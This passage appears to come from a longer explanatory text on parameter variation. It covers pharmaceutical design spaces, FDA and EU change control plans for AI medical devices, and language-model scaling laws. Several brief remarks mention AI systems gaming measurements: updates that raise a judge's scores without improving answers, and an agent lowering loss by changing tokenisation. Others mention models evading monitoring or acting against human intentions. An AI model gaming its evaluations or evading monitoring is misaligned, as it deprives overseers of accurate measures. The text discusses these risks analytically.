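Stacey and colleagues accept much of Vincenti's scheme but think it lacks a category for methods, meaning explicit procedures that engineers can teach to others. They consider placing methods in three of his existing categories and reject each one. Theoretical tools are things a method may use. Practical considerations concern what a design should be like, not how to arrive at it. Design instrumentalities come closest, since they include structured procedures, but Vincenti mainly discussed very general ways of thinking under that heading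 and said he had included it partly for balance.

Parameter variation illustrates the gap, because Vincenti devoted a chapter to the method but his categories have a clear place only for the data it produces. Adding a category for methods would not further distinguish engineering from science, however. Stacey and colleagues point out that scientists have similar methods, such as procedures for designing controlled experiments in psychology or sequencing DNA.

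Tomar (2026), in *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View*, looks for a difference in logical structure. His main example is fluid flow. Physicists had equations for it but could not use them to account for turbulence or the rate at which water leaves various openings, a problem related to the one Smeaton faced at his sluice. Engineers measured the flow and put empirical coefficients into their formulas.

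Engineers add a set of laws found by measurement (E) to the physicists' theory (T). T and E together are logically stronger than T alone because they rule out more possibilities, but they are less unified because T does not explain E. For Tomar, engineering knowledge is distinctive because E contains terms, such as the empirical coefficients, that have a meaning in measurement but no interpretation in T.

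The propeller charts fit this account only in part. Theory did not explain the exact shape of their curves, but thrust, power, density and speed have a clear meaning in physics. Weick's artificial section values are a better example. Tomar's criterion also does not clearly exclude ordinary science, because scientists often discover laws before they can explain them. In 1885, for example, Johann Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, and physicists had no theory to explain it until 1913.

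Tomar was responding to doubts about what he calls the autonomy thesis, the idea that technological knowledge is distinct from scientific knowledge. He reports Wybo Houkes's complaint that supporters of the thesis mostly infer it from a difference in goals, with science aiming at truth and technology at usefulness. Sven Ove Hansson objects that different goals do not guarantee different structures of knowledge. The historians Leonard Reich and Ronald Kline question whether scientists and engineers form entirely separate communities. Houkes and Anthonie Meijers, whom Stacey and colleagues cite, argue that many of the activities by which scientists and engineers gain knowledge are the same or differ only subtly.

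Zwart studied more than 250 engineering projects and distinguishes experiments that test a hypothesis from those that determine a relationship between variables, such as the Stanford tests. But this difference depends on the experimenter's purpose, and most laboratory experiments look much alike if described only by what the experimenter varies, controls and measures. For example, Heinrich Hertz used an induction coil to show that electromagnetic waves exist, and Guglielmo Marconi later used the same kind of coil to develop wireless telegraphy.

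The propeller case supports Vincenti's narrower conclusion that engineers can discover things they could not have derived from existing science. It does not show that these discoveries are a separate kind of knowledge. Munk used the Stanford measurements to study how propellers work, and Navy designers used measurements from the same laboratory to choose propellers for aircraft.

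## Rules that allow changes within a tested range: medicines and AI medical devices

Designers could decide for themselves how far to trust the Stanford propeller charts. Drug companies have less freedom because a regulator approves the manufacturing process along with the medicine, and they may need permission to change the process later. Since the mid-2000s, regulators have let companies submit something like a performance map with their applications and then change settings within an agreed region without further approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union have since adopted related rules for AI systems.

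### The design space

The rules for medicines come from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) is the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of a text that first took effect in 2006. The guideline defines a design space as the "multidimensional combination and interaction" of material properties and process settings that the company has shown "to provide assurance of quality".

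The definition matters because "working within the design space is not considered as a change." Moving outside the design space is a change, and normally starts a new regulatory procedure. The company proposes the design space, and the regulator assesses and approves it.

A design space is usually smaller than the mapped region, because it includes only the settings at which the product meets its quality limits. The company first lists the properties that matter, such as a tablet's purity, strength and how quickly it releases the drug. It then lists everything that might affect them. The guideline's example for a tablet includes spray rate, chopper speed, humidity and operator training. The company ranks these factors by risk and runs experiments on the most important ones. In its application, the company should also identify any factors it did not vary.

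EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle*, a companion text, uses a powder blender to show what a company gains from a design space. A conventional application fixes the speed at 20 turns a minute and the time at 20 minutes, and the company must notify the regulator if it changes either. With a design space, the company can choose any speed from 10 to 20 turns a minute and any time from 15 to 25 minutes. The total can therefore range from 150 to 500 turns, instead of being fixed at 400.

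### Why separate ranges do not add up

Many companies test one parameter at a time. This gives each parameter a proven acceptable range, within which the product meets its limits if all other parameters stay constant. The Q8 guideline states that a combination of such ranges does not make a design space.

For example, suppose that 90 percent of a tablet dissolves in the standard test at the usual settings, and the minimum is 80 percent. Raising either of two parameters to the top of its range lowers the amount dissolved by 8 percentage points. Raising one therefore gives 82 percent, which passes. If the two effects simply add, raising both gives 74 percent, which fails. If the parameters interact, the combined loss could be larger or smaller than 16 points, and testing one parameter at a time cannot show which.

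One example in the guideline concerns granulation, the step that turns powder into grains before pressing. Two parameters of this step affect how well the tablet dissolves, and the company wants dissolution above 80 percent. It fits a surrogate model, an equation called a response surface, that predicts dissolution for any pair of settings. The design space consists of the pairs for which the predicted dissolution is above 80 percent.

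- With parameter 1 at 46, parameter 2 can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5.
- With parameter 2 at 0.8, parameter 1 can be anywhere from 43 to 54.

The ranges of 43 to 54 for parameter 1 and 0 to 1.5 for parameter 2 don't show whether every combination within them works, including a corner such as 54 with 1.5. The guideline also gives a simpler, rectangular design space, in which parameter 1 runs from 44 to 53 and parameter 2 from 0 to 1.1. This rectangle leaves out some settings that work, such as 46 with 1.4, but operators can follow it without solving an equation.

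A second example adds friability, the tendency of a tablet to crumble. The company maps both properties against the same two parameters and may use only the region where both are acceptable. A third example concerns drying, where the final moisture should be 1 to 2 percent. Reaching that moisture is not enough, so the design space is a band around the path that temperature or pressure follows over time. Above the band too many impurities can form, and below it the particles can wear away.

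### The role of theory, and what companies must still monitor

The guideline encourages companies to understand the mechanism behind their results but does not require it. It lists studies that lead to "mechanistic understanding" as one way to learn more about a process, alongside designed experiments and mathematical models. The dissolution example does not explain why the two parameters matter. But regulators offer more flexibility to companies that show more scientific knowledge, and the guideline stresses that this knowledge matters rather than the volume of data.

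A company usually needs some understanding of the mechanism when it moves from a small trial plant to full production. It can develop a design space at any scale, but must justify applying it at another. The guideline recommends variables that do not depend on scale. For example, if stirring damages a product by shearing it, the company could limit the shear rate instead of the stirrer's speed. Durand and Lesley plotted their results against the advance ratio for much the same reason. But to choose shear rate, the company has to know that shear causes the damage.

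Companies do not have to find the edge of failure, the point beyond which the product no longer meets its limits. They may therefore know that a region is safe without knowing how sharply quality drops beyond it.

Testing continues after approval. At a minimum, the company must control the parameters and material properties that are critical to quality. It can also track results for trends and regularly test the full product to check that its prediction models still work. It may maintain those models under its own quality system as long as the design space stays the same, but it must go back to the regulator to change the boundary.

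Companies have been slow to use this freedom. *Implementation of Quality by Design (QbD) Principles in Regulatory Dossiers* (ter Horst, Turimella and colleagues, 2021) searched the public assessment reports of 494 medicines approved in the EU between 2014 and 2019. Of the 271 with full applications, 104 used quality by design, the broader approach that includes design spaces, and this share did not grow over the period. Among those products, the share claiming a design space rose from 6 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2018. In Japan, the average was about 2 percent between 2009 and 2018.

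ter Horst and colleagues point to high initial costs, doubts about the return and inconsistent treatment by regulators. Because they counted what the public reports mention, they may have missed some cases. They also did not compare the quality of medicines made with and without a design space, so their figures show how popular the scheme is, not how well it protects patients.

### Change control plans for AI devices

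Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain them on new data. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without another submission.

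The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025 and which is not legally binding. It recommends three parts, whose names come from FDA's edition of December 2024:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the company plans and the performance it expects from each.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It includes pass marks fixed in advance.
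- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The 2024 edition covers both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically. Companies must never use the test data during training, and those data should generally come from different sites. If a modified version misses its pass marks, FDA recommends that the company record the failure and not release the version, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

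Another rule prevents a series of small losses from becoming the standard for the next device. Manufacturers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

### An example: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. The first version used a neural network whose only input was the scan. The second adds a different type of network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these three values is missing, the software uses the first version.

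In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company. The new version had to identify more than 30 percent of the patients with the disease and clear more than 80 percent of those without it. The plan also required evidence that neither figure was 10 or more percentage points lower than the earlier version's.

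| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The second version passed. Allowing for sampling error, the change in the first rate was between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 9.1, and the change in the second was between a loss of 0.5 and a gain of 3.7. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that the new one was correct for eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. The test therefore gives good evidence that the new version is not much worse, but only weak evidence that it is better.

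The 10-point margin is wide for a device that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. With a true loss of just under 10 points, the device would miss about eight more of the 83 patients, nearly a quarter of those the first version found.

The original study of version 1 used the same 300 patients. None had been in the training data, and testing both versions on the same patients makes small differences easier to detect. But if a company keeps testing new versions on one group, it risks choosing a version that happens to suit that group. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new external validation.

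The tests covered a fairly wide range of equipment, with scanners from four manufacturers and scan slices from 1 to 5 millimetres thick. The patients were less varied, since all came from two US sites and 86 percent were white. Each version found the disease in only 11.8 percent of the patients who had it but whose lungs still worked well, a weakness not visible in the overall figures.

### The European rule

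The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them, a process called conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

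The Act has a specific rule for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to their algorithm and performance do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them, as the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* interprets the general definition as also exempting planned retraining.

The European rule resembles the American one but gives companies less guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the planned changes. A vague description could leave the provider, the assessor and the authorities with different ideas of what the first assessment allowed.

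The duties for high-risk systems have no track record yet because they have not started to apply. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date for medical devices. The amendment also allows the European Commission to relax some of the duties where other product laws already give equal protection, and the Commission must specify these by 2 August 2027.

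Medical devices must also comply with a separate EU law, under which an update may still require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues write that the resulting costs often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. The Commission proposed adding change control plans to that law in December 2025, but the legislature was still considering the proposal in August 2026.

### How much companies use the plans

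American companies have been able to use change control plans for longer, but most makers of AI devices do not use them. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found this in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* and called it a "missed opportunity", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Regulators still favour the idea. FDA refused a petition to exempt some image-reading devices from review and reaffirmed the plans as its preferred way of handling later changes, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators completed a document on how other countries could adopt the plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

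Use may be low partly because a company has to know what it will want to change before it sells the device. Freyer and colleagues note that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict this. They add that, in practice, a plan allows only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept.

### Limiting performance instead of parameters

A more basic objection is that a retrained model has no equivalent of the blender's speed and time. Retraining can change millions of internal numbers at once, and nobody could test a range for each of them, let alone their combinations. A company therefore cannot define a design space for a neural network.

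Supporters of the plans can reply that the limits apply to the results. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a system may adapt if it follows the agreed procedure and stays safe and effective "as measured by predefined specifications". Drug regulation has a partial precedent. In another version of the Q12 blender example, the company does not have to report changes to speed or time, because the controls focus on the measured quality of the blend.

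A change control plan lets regulators control a retrained model without understanding its internal numbers, but it lacks much of what a performance map provides. A drug manufacturer with a design space can predict that new settings will work before making any tablets, while a device company with a change control plan has to build and test each new version to find out. The Q8 guideline warns drug companies that "quality cannot be tested into products", yet a developer who cannot predict the effect of retraining has to rely heavily on testing.

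This makes the choice of measurements more important. Fibresolve's old and new versions each flagged 63 of the 300 patients, but each flagged five patients that the other did not. A retrained model could keep the same overall error rates while making its mistakes on different people. Subgroup tests help detect this, though small groups give imprecise results. Only eight patients with the disease lacked the extra information that the new version needs, far too few to measure accurately how well its fallback mode performs.

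Devices that write free text, like general-purpose language models, are harder to test than those that answer yes or no. Developers increasingly use another language model as a judge to score the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standard of accuracy for such judges. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency suggested retesting modified devices on benchmarks and asked how to evaluate an AI supervisor. If a company uses a judge's scores to choose an update, the update may raise those scores without improving the device's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore proposes that the company document a separate clinical evaluation of the change under its modification protocol.

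## Scaling laws and tuning experiments in the training of language models

An automatic training process sets the billions of adjustable numbers in a language model, and the developer controls only the settings of that process. These include the size of the model, the amount of text it is trained on and the learning rate, which is how far each training step changes the numbers. A large training run costs so much that developers can usually do it only once, so they first vary the settings in many small runs. They then fit curves, called scaling laws, to the results and use them to plan the large run.

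A scaling law is a surrogate model, like the polynomials for ship propellers. But the developer of a large model needs predictions far outside the range tested, whereas a ship designer can usually stay within it.

### What developers vary and measure

Most scaling laws involve three quantities. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, which developers call its parameters. (In parameter variation the word means a setting that the experimenter changes, so N is itself a parameter in that sense.) D is the number of tokens, or words and pieces of words, in the training text. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so

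C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the text.

The usual measure of performance is the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 7. A better model has a lower loss and therefore a lower perplexity.

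### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported tests at OpenAI on models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. They also varied the shape of the model and the batch size, which is the amount of text it processes in each training step. When neither text nor compute was in short supply, the loss followed a power law:

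L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

Doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for the amount of training text and compute, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

When Kaplan and colleagues kept a model's total size fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. This let them leave the model's shape out of their formulas.

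They also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". The best model size appeared to grow as the 0.73 power of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. At large enough scales, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for text allowed. The two curves crossed at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Within two years, developers were training models with nearly that much compute.

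### Hoffmann's 400 models

Most of those developers had followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both learned from 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were much too large for the amount of text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best size for a given budget by three methods:

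- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Small models lacked capacity and large ones saw too little text, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

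The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 when estimated from the training curves, C^0.49 from the minimum-loss points at fixed compute, and C^0.46 from the fitted formula. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

Gopher had used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets, so applying the result at that scale was a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

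### Working through the formula

Hoffmann's formula for the loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not completely predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from limited training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

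| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Remaining loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for text | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Making the model four times smaller raises the loss by 0.031, but the extra text lowers it by 0.088. The predicted perplexity falls from 7.3 to 6.9. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used about 17 percent more compute than Gopher, but this hardly affects the comparison, since cutting its text to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's compute would raise its predicted loss by less than 0.01.

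### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate. Developers normally lower it gradually during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. A model partway through that schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs look worse than they were, which favoured small models trained for a long time when budgets were small. The best model size therefore appeared to grow faster with budget than it did.

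Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this plausible explanation was mostly wrong. They reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets and looked for the changes that would turn it into Hoffmann's. Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of the run was not essential, and three other factors explained the difference.

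One was the cost of the model's last layer, which produces a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had left the parameters for the vocabulary out of N and C because this gave cleaner curves. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but it matters a great deal for a small one:

| Model | Parameters without vocabulary | Vocabulary parameters |
|---|---|---|
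| 2 layers, width 128 | 0.4 million | 6.4 million |
| 48 layers, width 1,600 | 1,475 million | 80 million |

The larger of these models is 3,750 times the size of the smaller by the 2020 count, but only about 230 times with the vocabulary included. A trend fitted to small models can therefore make the best size seem to grow faster than it does. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes much of the disagreement to this way of counting, combined with the small scale of the 2020 experiments.

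The length of the warm-up also mattered. Developers start training with a very low learning rate and raise it over the first steps. Kaplan and colleagues usually raised it over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Hoffmann's results suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 80 million parameters would finish training by the time the warm-up ended. Many of Kaplan's 2020 models were around that size or smaller.

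The remaining cause was the tuning of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Its best settings change with the scale of the run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same batch size for most of their models. When Porian and colleagues corrected all three problems, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

Kaplan and colleagues varied the right features over a very wide range, and their curves fitted the results well. They went wrong by holding other settings at values that suited some models better than others. Smeaton avoided a similar mistake with his windmills when he found that wider sails needed a different angle. Holding a setting constant removes its influence only if its best value does not depend on the feature being tested. Otherwise, the tests measure the feature's effect combined with the effect of increasingly bad tuning.

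The good fit did little to reveal the problem, because the advice on model size depended on much smaller differences in loss than the overall trend did. Loss changes slowly with model size near the minimum of each curve, so a slight disadvantage for one kind of run can move the minimum a long way.

### Errors in the fitted curve

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann's formula and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, that rounding had made the published constants less accurate, and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow.

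The effect is easiest to see by calculating the best model for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the lowest loss gives

N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
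| Best number of tokens | 3.0 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 18 |

The optimal model under the refitted formula is almost exactly the one that Hoffmann and colleagues built. They had chosen its size in line with their other two methods. They themselves had projected 40 billion parameters from the formula, presumably because they used unrounded constants.

Both sets of constants predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, and their predictions for each model differ by less than 0.04. But one set gives a recommended model size more than twice as large as the other's. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats such cases as an example of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for very different models fitting the same data about equally well.

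The main advice has held up better than the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the recorded model sizes and found that the key results still held when those errors were sizeable.

Extrapolation remains less reliable than interpolation. *Skaling* (2026) compared formulas inside and outside the range of the runs used to fit them, and found that the error of Hoffmann's formula was about three times as large far outside that range as within it. When the fit used an L-shaped selection of runs instead of the full grid, the error far outside the range was four times larger still.

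Hoffmann's formula contains no interaction between model size and the amount of text, which may be a weakness. Doubling the text lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* proposes a formula that links the two effects, as the 2020 formula did. With the full grid, the new formula nearly halved the error within the tested range but barely improved predictions far outside it. With the L-shaped selection, it cut the error far outside the range to about a sixth.

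*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users also pays to run the model. According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30 percent more compute, but each token would cost about half as much to generate. For this reason, developers now often train small models for much longer than Hoffmann's rule suggests.

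### Learning rates and reinforcement learning

Porian's results imply that developers need to measure the effects of the learning rate as well as those of model size and training text. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly, which wastes compute. Porian and colleagues fitted scaling laws for the best learning rate and batch size. They also found that the optimiser setting that controls how long earlier steps influence later ones needs careful tuning when batches are small.

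Houyi Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran a much larger set of tests, training about 3,700 models. In their formula, the best learning rate is proportional to N^−0.713 × D^0.307, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training text. If both grow tenfold, the best rate falls by about 60 percent, so a developer who copied the rate from a small run would set it far too high. The best batch size depended mainly on the amount of text.

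These laws cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study this stage in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted S-shaped curves, in which performance rises with compute and then levels off.

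In these experiments, some choices of method raised the performance ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one. With the best recipe, the first half or so of a 100,000-hour run was enough to forecast its final result. Such a forecast helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it extrapolates only about twofold, compared with 190-fold for Chinchilla.

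### What the loss leaves out

People use language models to answer questions and write programs, so a developer also needs to know how loss relates to these abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide changes in what a model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend only 39 percent of the time.

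Loss and accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose each model answers ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the other, so it gets only nine right but has a lower loss of 0.10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. A more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence, but the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

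In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees training better text predictors as the main source of progress in AI.

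As evidence for the proposal, OpenAI gave the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which suggests that pretraining began to improve much faster.

The same figures show that loss can miss large improvements in a model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. Most of the progress must have come after pretraining. This fits Epoch AI's finding, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April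 2024, roughly when companies were turning to reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because loss per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. OpenAI changed how it divides text with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and was now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It cannot register anything that a model learns through reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the figures for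 four OpenAI models:

| Model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about the same as o1 and o3 |
| o1 | 142.5 | about the same as GPT-4o |
| o3 | 149 | about the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | lower than o3 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that a company could easily avoid a limit by changing its training to raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Companies that could not improve pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

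The table strongly supports Kaplan's first objection, but it does not show that a limit would be useless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held elsewhere, a limit on perplexity could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to companies facing a limit, since they would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

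The two proposals are also closer than they may seem, because Pachocki had allowed for other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. None of these can be inferred from the loss, and neither can the changes in behaviour that sometimes follow fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. After OpenAI published its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

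### Tuning experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now change a setting, train a model and measure the result on their own. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released a simple program for this called *autoresearch*. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks the loss. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise discards it. It can run about 12 experiments an hour. Loss is measured per byte of text instead of per token, so the agent cannot lower the measured loss merely by changing how the text is divided into tokens.

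Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent found around 20 changes that also helped a larger model, cutting the time to train it to a given standard by about 11 percent. The check on the larger model was essential because five-minute training runs, like the fixed schedule Kaplan and colleagues used, favour whatever learns fastest at the start.

The agent's search procedure is close to the adaptive one-factor-at-a-time plans that Frey and colleagues studied, so its log contains little information about how the changes interact. A developer could ask an agent to test a full grid instead, but that would take much more compute.

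Faster experiments also make fitted scaling laws go out of date sooner. A better training method changes the constants in these laws, so developers have to fit them again. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

### Theories of the scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They hoped for an equivalent of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the gas law from the motion of those molecules. Researchers have since proposed several candidate theories.

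One is the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023), which assumes that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that the text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on all the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives

remaining loss ∝ n^−s

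If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the loss follows a power law in N, as in the experiments. The exponent s comes from the distribution of skills in the text, and nobody knows how to measure that distribution fully in advance.

*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives a power law from repetition in the data, using a simplified model that is easier to analyse than a real language model. The exponent depends on how redundant the data are. Both theories could explain why the slope differs between datasets. But power laws can arise in many ways, so finding one does little to show which theory is correct.

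Another line of theory has been more directly useful to developers. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to adjust a model's starting values and learning rates as it becomes wider, so that the best settings stay nearly the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. This is a form of similitude, and it saves tests much as the advance ratio did for propellers. Developers still have to find the small model's best settings by experiment, and the method does not predict the large model's loss.

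None of these theories yet replaces the experiments. To calculate what size a large model should be, a developer would need very accurate constants for the particular dataset and training method. The two fits to Hoffmann's data put b at 0.28 and 0.37, and this difference, together with those in the other constants, moved the recommended size from 32 to 72 billion parameters.

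## Circuits and programs found by machine search

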